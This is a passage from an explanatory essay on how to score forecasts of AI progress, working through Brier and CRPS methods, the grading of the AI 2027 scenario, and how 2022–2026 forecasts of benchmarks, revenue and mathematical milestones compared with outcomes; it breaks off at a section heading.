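Surveys often ask for forecasts of benchmark values, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses one such survey. If a forecaster gives one number for each benchmark, an analyst can measure the errors and check whether the benchmarks with the highest predicted scores had the highest actual scores. To measure calibration, the analyst also needs a range for each forecast, to count how many results fall inside it. Value forecasts have an advantage over date forecasts because every question closes on the same day, whatever the result.

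Forecasts that don't define their terms are the hardest to make scoreable. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with nine predictions for the next twelve months, the last of which is "AGI 2027". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that this is the only one of the nine predictions without a definition. Lee compares it with the forecast of an expert panel, which defines AGI as beating the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost, and puts the median date at 2050. Some of the 23-year gap between the two forecasts may come from differences in what they mean by AGI.

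A third party can make a published forecast scoreable by adding what it lacks, such as a precise definition or a probability. The AI company Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined the event more precisely and gave it a probability of about 6%. The score will apply to the essay's forecast, not Anthropic's, because Anthropic never stated the 6%.

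### From a date to probabilities

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gives a milestone a median arrival time of four years and an 80% range of two to eight years. The range leaves a 10% chance that it arrives earlier and a 10% chance that it arrives later. To find the probability for any other date, the analyst has to assume a shape for the curve that passes through those three points. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. It fits this forecast exactly, because two years is half the median and eight years is double it. The probability that the milestone arrives within t years is then

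P(t) = Φ(ln(t/4) / 0.541)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its middle. The 0.541 is the spread of the curve. It equals ln 2 divided by 1.28, because 10% of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above the middle.

If the milestone arrives after a year and a half, the forecast has these errors in its first four years:

| End of year | Stated probability | Reached by then? | Squared error |
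|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | No | 0.00 |
| 2 | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| 4 | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |

The mean is 0.39, much worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every year. But all four errors come from one arrival, so they are not four separate pieces of evidence about the forecaster.

The curve also shows how surprising the arrival was. The forecaster gave a 3.5% probability to arrival within a year and a half, so the milestone came at the 3.5th percentile of the forecast. One early arrival proves little, since even a calibrated forecaster would see one this early about once in 29 milestones. Over many milestones, a calibrated forecaster should see arrivals spread evenly from the 0th to the 100th percentile. If they bunch near 0, the forecast dates are too late, and if they bunch at both ends, the forecast ranges are too narrow.

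The choice of curve affects the tails of the forecast more than the score. A log-logistic curve through the same three points has fatter tails and gives 1.2% instead of 0.5% for the first year, but the mean Brier score is still 0.39.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The number of years that the analyst checks has a larger effect. Over eight years instead of four, the same forecast and the same arrival score 0.22, because the forecaster gave high probabilities to the later years and the milestone had long since arrived. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) removes this choice. It is the limit of the yearly method, in which the analyst checks at every moment, never stops, and adds up the squared errors instead of averaging them:

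CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − d(t))² dt

Here F(t) is the stated probability that the milestone arrives by time t, and d(t) is 0 before it arrives and 1 afterwards. The score is in years, and lower is better. For the arrival at a year and a half, the score is 1.77 years. Adding up the yearly squared errors, continued past year eight, gives almost the same figure.

A forecast that gives a single date and no range can also be scored with CRPS. The stated probability jumps from 0 to 1 on the predicted date, so the squared error is 1 between that date and the real one, and 0 everywhere else. The score is therefore the number of years by which the forecast missed. A forecast of "in exactly four years" would score 2.5, worse than the 1.77 for the forecast with a range. If the milestone had arrived in exactly four years, the single date would have scored 0 and the range 0.53.

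An average CRPS can mislead when some milestones are further away than others. The forecaster in the example gave equal probability to an arrival before two years and one after eight, yet an arrival at two years scores 1.33 and one at eight scores 2.51. Distant milestones therefore dominate an average measured in years. An analyst can avoid this by computing the score on the logarithm of time, which treats half the median and double the median alike.

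Like the Brier score, the CRPS can be split into uncertainty, miscalibration and discrimination. The simplest way is to apply Murphy's split at every date and add up the parts. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, object that this treats each date separately, although the forecaster stated a whole curve. They instead apply Siegert's version of Murphy's split to whole curves. Their method replaces each stated curve with a corrected one learned from the record, requiring that forecasts of later arrival get later corrected curves. It uses a single curve made from all the actual arrival times in place of the base rate.

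An older method groups only forecasts with identical curves. Forecasters rarely state the same curve twice, so nearly every milestone gets its own group and the method fails to separate calibration from discrimination. Murphy's decomposition fails in the same way when a forecaster never repeats a number.

### Milestones that have not arrived yet

An analyst can compute a percentile or a full CRPS only for a milestone whose arrival date is known. Scoring only the milestones that AI systems have already reached selects for early arrivals, which makes any forecaster's predicted dates look too late.

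Suppose a forecaster gives the curve above to each of 20 milestones, and the curve is exactly right. After three years, AI systems should have reached about 30% of them, or six. All six will have arrived before their four-year median, because only three years have passed. Half of them will typically have arrived within 2.3 years, and their average percentile will be about 15 instead of 50. An analyst who looked only at these six would wrongly conclude that the forecaster's dates were almost twice as far away as they should have been.

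An analyst can fix a cut-off date and score every milestone on the forecaster's original list. Suppose the forecaster's curve gives each of 20 milestones a 30% probability of arriving within three years, and six do. Those six count as 1 and the other fourteen as 0. The average forecast and the base rate are both 30%, so there is no bias. For the CRPS, the analyst stops the integral at the cut-off date. The truncated score is still proper because it is a sum of Brier scores.

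The list of milestones must come from the forecaster rather than the news, because a list of notable AI achievements leaves out the milestones AI has not reached. The analyst should also choose the cut-off date before looking at the results, because a date just after a burst of progress would favor the most optimistic forecasters. Even a well-chosen cut-off tests only part of the forecast curve. After three years, an analyst cannot tell whether the forecaster was right to leave a 10% chance that a milestone would take more than eight years.

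The trap matters because it alone can produce the conclusion that forecasters were too slow. Todd (2026) reached that conclusion about the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd's own forecasts mostly avoid the trap because they are about capabilities at a fixed date, the end of 2026.

Deadlines create a similar problem. If someone predicts that AI will do something by 2030, the prediction can come true in 2027 but cannot fail until 2030. An analyst who counts only settled predictions will therefore find mostly successes in the early years.

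### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario of rapid AI progress. It describes, period by period, how AI systems might take over coding and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. It gives many dated figures but no probabilities for them. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, has since publicly graded the figures several times.

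In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published the first grading, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier for each prediction. A multiplier of 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. At 0.65, a development that takes 20 months in the scenario would take about 31.

The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The scenario also predicted a company valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, but that valuation was not reached until October.

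Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results over categories such as compute (the computing power used to train and run AI) and revenue. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method, and they chose roughly 65% as the headline figure. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A footnote to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains that they reject these higher figures because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which they consider less central to tracking AI progress. Their reason is sensible, but the same 15 predictions can still produce figures from 58% to 84%.

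Averages within a category can hide errors in opposite directions. One of the graders wrote in a comment on the AI blog Second Thoughts that an 80% figure for finances combined revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, with valuation.

The multiplier also depends on the starting point. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a central version of the scenario's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph that the AI Futures Project originally published, which contained an error. The baseline for AI's effect on the speed of research was also wrong. The AI Futures Project wrote in a comment on its blog that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high, and that the speed-up had only reached about that level by late 2025. The multiplier therefore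 shows little progress in a year when the group believes there was a lot.

The figure has risen since. A note added in July 2026 put it at about 75%, and in its August update the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging method. Some of the change between February and August may come from scoring a different set of predictions, because the group dropped the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, including the SWE-bench one, and the late-2025 compute forecasts.

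METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In the latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used these estimates to calculate that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times, a level that the scenario did not reach until five months later. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no large deliberate slowdown.

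Unlike the scenario, the November update also contains a probability that has since been tested. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November 2026 below 4%. If METR's estimate is right, a 4% forecast has a Brier score of 0.92. One such miss cannot establish miscalibration, but it shows that the model predicted much slower acceleration than the scenario did.

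Grading the scenario as a forecast has a more basic problem. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to it saying that 2027 had been their modal (most likely) year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the takeoff had already moved to 2028 before publication, but the group kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, an earlier step, was 2030.

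When the possible delays stretch further than the possible early arrivals, the most likely date comes before the median. The lognormal curve above has its median at four years but its peak at almost exactly three, and gives only a 29% chance of arrival by then. If a forecaster with perfect probabilities published those most likely dates, about 71% of the milestones would arrive later than published, and one that arrived at its median would have a pace of 3/4, or 75%. The match with the July figure is a coincidence, since the two-to-eight-year range is only an example. But the scenario's forecasters should have expected a pace somewhat below 1 if their own medians were right.

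Chaining events together widens the gap. Suppose a scenario contains ten steps that must happen in sequence, each with a median length of four months and an 80% range of two to eight. If the writer gives every step its most likely length, the story takes 30 months. The average total is 46 months, and if the steps are independent, the chance of finishing within 30 is only about 1%. AI 2027 was also written one period at a time, but it was rewritten from scratch after a first version and drew on trend extrapolations and expert feedback, so the effect on its dates was probably much smaller.

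The multiplier therefore measures something close to bias, namely whether the scenario's events come earlier or later than written, but it cannot measure calibration. To measure calibration, an analyst could convert the dates and ranges that the same authors publish alongside the scenario, as described above. Since August 2026, however, those forecasts have been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, the condition fails and nobody can score the forecasts.

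### Hit rates

Many public records only count how many predictions came true. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial hit earns half a point. Publishing this record with a justification for every verdict is commendable, but a hit rate measures neither calibration nor discrimination.

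The 69 predictions carry no probabilities, so their calibration can't be calculated from their 48% hit rate. Suppose one forecaster made them all believing that each had a 48% chance of coming true, and another made them all believing that each was certain. Both would have the same hit rate, but the first would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25, while the second would have a miscalibration of 0.27 and a Brier score of 0.52. Neither would have any discrimination, because each gave the same probability to every prediction.

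A ledger of this kind also contains only events that the authors expected to happen. Measuring discrimination would also require events they thought unlikely. The closest substitute is the report's record by topic. Across its 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024, with half credit for partial hits, the report scored 75% on industry and 38% each on geopolitics and investment. This gap would be evidence of discrimination if the authors had said beforehand that they were surer about industry.

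Hit rates depend mostly on what people choose to predict. The report favors unlikely events and states that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". By contrast, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies' claims, reports a high hit rate. His *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. One of his new predictions is that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027. Comparing his 94% with the report's 48% would be weak evidence of who understands AI better. His label does allow a rough check of calibration, since 16 out of 17 is about right if "high confidence" means 90% or 95%.

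A forecast's score also depends on who grades it. The State of AI Report gave itself 5 out of 10 for its 2024 predictions, but the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, thought it could have claimed 7 or 8. Lee describes the report's rule that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them. The rule is strict, but it can deny full credit to a forecast that was partly right. For example, the report predicted a backlash against data centres, and their construction did become a campaign issue in the United States. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* still records the verdict as "partial", because the forecast had also said that the backlash would affect the 2026 election results.

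A one-year deadline also gives a late event the same score as one that never happens. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It recorded a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. If the authors had given a median date and a range, the CRPS would have given them partial credit. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) keeps the same format. One new prediction is that an AI agent will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks after a month of working for customers, with no change to its underlying model. This is much more precise than "AGI 2027", and the authors could add a probability in a few seconds.

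When a claim has no clear test, the grader has to choose one, and that choice can decide the verdict. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. But headcount measures whether hospitals replaced radiologists, and Hinton also claimed that deep learning would read scans better. A grader who tested accuracy on scans might have reached a different verdict. The Ledger's September issue listed one hit among five settled forecasts, a rate that depends heavily on such choices and on the site's policy of collecting the loudest predictions.

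Some graders use softer verdicts. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and finds three claims on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. It also usefully states in advance what evidence would change each verdict. But "on track" is itself a forecast by the grader, so no scoring rule can use it as an outcome.

### How wording decides an outcome

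A probability and a deadline aren't always enough to make a forecast scoreable. Ajeya Cotra, who has forecast AI progress for years, made ten predictions for 2026 that had both. She chose five kinds of task, and for each she named an easier version that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She reviewed the predictions on 13 August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

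Some of her forecasts were easy to resolve. She had given an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems got perfect scores. She had given a 20% chance that AI would organise a wedding for 100 guests, which she considered far from happening. The outcomes of three others depend on how one reads the question.

The maths prediction was that AI would write, from scratch, a paper that could get published in a top journal or conference. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra at first thought the prediction had come true. Several people replied that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper. Read literally, the prediction had not yet come true, but Cotra decided that AI had met it "in spirit" because she had mainly been thinking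 about the mathematics.

An easier task, forecast at 80%, was for the AI to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, food and decorations. Cotra used two AI models to help with grading. One model's answer was that this had probably happened but hadn't been documented, and the other's was that it probably hadn't happened. Cotra graded it unclear because an agent might manage it if someone put in an impractical amount of effort. The question did not specify whether the task had to have been done or only had to be possible.

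The third case was a four-minute video with at least two characters, "somewhat-coherent" events and no "glaringly obvious" visual errors, made from a one-paragraph prompt. Several companies appeared to offer this, but the best examples the models found were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. Cotra counted it as not yet achieved, though someone with a looser idea of "somewhat-coherent" could disagree.

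These three readings change the score a lot. The strict version below counts all three as failures, and the generous one counts them as successes. Both use her judgment that AI had probably met the prediction about making a simple visual novel.

| Reading | 80% group reached | 20% group reached | Bias | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 points | 0.16 | 0.86 |
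| Generous | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | −10 points | 0.10 | 0.92 |

Cotra expected too much progress on the strict reading and too little on the generous one. The ranking hardly changes, partly because she built each pair from an easier and a harder task, which almost anyone would have put in the right order.

The strict reading is also unfair to Cotra, because she gave probabilities for the end of December and the table uses outcomes from August. The number of tasks that had come true could still rise by December, but it could not fall. She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Like the AI 2027 multiplier, this is a judgment about pace, and it rests mainly on maths, where her predictions were furthest behind events. She had made the opposite error on benchmarks a year earlier. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about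 scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

Better wording in January would have settled most of this. The maths question could have asked whether, by 31 December 2026, a journal on a named list would accept a paper with proofs and text written by an AI system. That would have left little room for dispute. But journals often take many months to review a paper, so the answer would also have depended on how quickly they work, and forecasters would have had to lower their probabilities to allow for that.

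## What scored AI forecasts from 2022 to 2026 show

Since 2022 several organisations have collected forecasts of AI progress from hundreds of people at a time. Most of the forecasts that can now be compared with events were too slow. AI systems usually scored higher on benchmarks and reached milestones sooner than the typical forecaster expected, and AI companies earned more. The size of the error varied with the group and the topic, and on a few topics, such as public concern about AI, forecasters expected too much. The forecasts provide far less evidence about discrimination, because AI reached nearly every milestone in them whose outcome is known.

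### Forecasts made in 2022

The oldest of the large records comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the tournament's first results. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers.

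Three of these were about AI scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition maths problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). A fourth asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
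|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, these give the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58, while forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25. All four events happened, so the uncertainty and discrimination terms of the score are both zero, and each group's entire score comes from miscalibration. Questions that all resolve the same way cannot show whether forecasters are good at discrimination.

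Comparing the figures with 50% is harsh, because any particular result looks somewhat unlikely beforehand. It is fairer to read each figure as the chance of a result at least this good. If a calibrated forecaster's four figures were independent, they would average 9.7% or less about once in 1,000 tries, and 24.6% or less about once in 25. But all four results reflect progress in language models. If they were perfectly correlated, they would count as one result, and the chances would be about one in ten and one in four.

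The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and experts' was $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and experts' was 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect optimism about technology as much as knowledge of AI.

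Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants, including superforecasters, still failed to beat two simple rules, one that forecast no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence of beating "no change" but not of beating the trend. Tetlock's experts had also lost to trend extrapolation in the 2005 study. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, but "no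 change" would have been a terrible forecast for the AI benchmarks.

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run risks deserve more trust. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, but the correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. More questions close in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Both groups will score almost perfectly if the answer is no and very badly if it is yes, so this question alone will do little to separate them.

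### Benchmark scores at the end of 2025

Around the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 participants, whom the organisers had recruited mainly on X and through a newsletter. The participants were unusually impressed by AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

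| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

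On RE-Bench, the code the AI starts with scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. Participants expected AI to score above 1 within the year, and it did. In May, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) noted that a model had already beaten the median human expert when both had 32 hours. Some participants forecast scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI estimates is the highest possible.

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was 6.6 points too low on average. It was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 20 too low on Cybench, 13 too low on OSWorld and 1 too low on FrontierMath. Most of this bias comes from Cybench, without which the average would be 2 points too low. Some participants had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The OSWorld score has risen from 66.3% to 72.6% since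 Epoch AI first published its analysis. With the earlier figure, the median forecast would be 5 points too low on average.

The 40% forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by accident, because it combined forecasts that were much too low with others that were somewhat too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on the benchmark, up from 2%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3 had beaten earlier participants' median forecast for the end of 2025 a year early. According to Epoch AI, the median before the o3 announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median after it was about 10 points too high.

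A different group forecast the same FrontierMath score half a year later and did worse. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed about once a month since June 2025. The first three surveys drew 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, 60 superforecasters, and 1,400 members of the public. In the first survey, the median expert forecast 31% for the end of 2025, which was 10 points too low, and the median member of the public forecast 27%, which was 14 points too low.

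Part of the difference comes from the starting scores that participants saw. The AI Digest listed a score of 24% for o3, which OpenAI had measured itself. The panel's question listed 19%, from Epoch AI's own tests, where scores are often lower.

An outdated starting figure distorted another of the panel's forecasts much more. Todd, a panel member, reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the real figure was 5.7%. The question listed 2% as the share of work hours in September 2024, based on an early version of a survey-based study. A later version of that study implied about 4.1% for November 2024, so people who thought they were forecasting a doubling in a little over a year had forecast no growth. A bad starting figure can look like a forecaster's bias, but it is easier to prevent than most biases.

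### Ranges, revenue and risk levels

The AI Digest survey also provides the most direct evidence about calibration. Participants could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value, and on each question between a quarter and two-fifths of respondents gave a usable one.

| Question | Usable ranges | Share containing the true value |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
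| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| AI company revenue | 111 | 57.7% |
| Public concern about AI | 111 | 73.0% |

Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, almost exactly the share the participants claimed. Tetlock's experts were much more overconfident. However, the 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes, and everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same number. If every participant had given the same range, the share for each question would have been either 0% or 100%. The people who added a range may also have been more careful than the rest.

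The ranges did worst on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have produced about $22 billion from the correct start. The outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the gap, and underestimated growth explains the rest.

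Cotra, who made the paired predictions for 2026, came third in this survey despite missing badly on revenue, which she had forecast at about $17 billion. In Planned Obsolescence she explains that she had misread the question as asking for total revenue during 2025, but concludes that this made no difference because she had just multiplied the starting figure by a plausible growth rate. She notes that her errors were the opposite of what people usually expect, which is that forecasters will underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

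Participants also overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that the share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem would rise from about 0.4% to 2%. It reached about 0.6%. Epoch AI suspects that many participants simply picked a small round number.

The survey's only yes-or-no questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its published risk ratings for its own models. The median participant gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. The three forecasts average 52%, with a bias of −48 points and a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. They are weak evidence about foresight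 because participants had to predict how OpenAI would classify its models as well as what the models could do.

Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the year's benchmark results slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference was well within the range of chance. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observes that the world is "naively" on track for human-level AI by 2030, since the median participant expected it by then and was about right on benchmarks. But participants with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the results support their dates equally. People can agree on benchmark forecasts and still disagree on timelines because they disagree about how well a high score predicts ability at ordinary work.

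### Forecasts that AI overtook in 2026

In its first survey, the expert panel also forecast FrontierMath scores for later years. The organisers asked each participant for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecast. The table gives the median answer for each percentile.

| End of | Experts' median | Experts' lower and upper figures | Public's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 23% and 41% | 27% |
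| 2027 | 55% | 38% and 70% | 38% |
| 2030 | 75% | 52% and 93% | 50% |

The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, just inside the experts' range. By September 2026 it was 94%, according to Todd, already above the experts' upper figure for 2030. One result above the upper figure would prove little, but this one was far above it. Murphy and colleagues turn each person's three answers into a full probability curve, and one of the shapes they use is a beta distribution. A beta distribution fitted to the experts' three figures for 2027 would give about a 2% chance of a score of 94% or more.

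In their written reasons, participants with high forecasts pointed to the speed of recent progress, which they expected to continue, and thought maths suited language models because a computer can check the answers. Those with low forecasts thought that the fastest gains were over, or that the models only imitate patterns in text and would never excel at difficult maths. The low forecasts have turned out to be too low, though a forecaster could have been right about the benchmark score for the wrong reasons.

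The same thing happened faster in programming. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025. The benchmark's problems change over time, which may explain the difference.

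These percentages are imprecise because GPT-5.2 was tested on only 15 hard problems. Each was worth almost 7 percentage points, so the experts' 14% meant about two problems. One reader of the institute's article pointed out that when the survey opened, the four best models had solved one problem each and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, which is a clear improvement but a smaller one than the jump in the top score suggests.

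In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the programming tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The best result when the survey opened on 20 April was an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The experts' median implied that the task length would double in about seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the best result had doubled in less than three weeks.

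Forecasts of 2026 revenue were no more accurate. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue at the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they had reached $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027, an aggressive scenario, projected $38 billion for the largest AI company in September, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Todd has also published his own results, which is useful because he was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel. Of the five forecasts he counts, three were still consistent with his ranges in October 2026. In the other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, progress had been much faster than he expected. He had forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, barely more than the median expert had expected for 2025, and 97% for 2030. One reason he gives is that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he did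 not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the slower and faster trends. He also thinks he misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

It is too early to tell whether many of the panel's other forecasts are too high or too low. For example, it expects self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030 and 15% of adults to use AI for companionship daily. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace of change is therefore strongest for benchmarks and company revenue, and weak for the wider economy.

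### Famous problems in mathematics

Forecasters were furthest off on when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes for these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054, but that AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

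The researchers expected to wait almost 30 years, but the wait seems to have been 21 months. On a lognormal curve with its median in 2054, an 80% range that included 2026 would have to extend to about 2520. The survey's forecast may have been nearly that wide. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents in this series of surveys gave pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers before combining the curves. The combined curve is wide because some respondents expected a milestone soon and others expected it centuries away. The median year alone is not enough to calculate how much probability the researchers gave to 2026.

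The expert panel was closer, but its question was easier because it also counted AI that "substantially" assisted in a solution. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. If the Navier–Stokes solution stands, those forecasts get Brier scores of 0.64 and 0.16. A quarter of the experts gave 10% or less for 2030, which would score 0.81 or worse, and another quarter gave 50% or more, which would score 0.25 or better. Todd gave 7% for the end of 2027. He had expected AI to do well on difficult problems with known answers long before it had new ideas.

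Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt seems to have been right on an important question, but one success cannot show whether he can tell likely milestones from unlikely ones or expects all of them soon.

The same series of surveys is best known for its forecasts of when AI will outperform people at every task, which nobody can score yet. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median was 2061 in the results published in 2018 and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The review leaves open whether researchers learned from AI's progress or kept to an old habit of predicting such AI in 15 to 25 years. The maths result suggests that their forecasts were still too late for at least one milestone.

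### Which groups were furthest off

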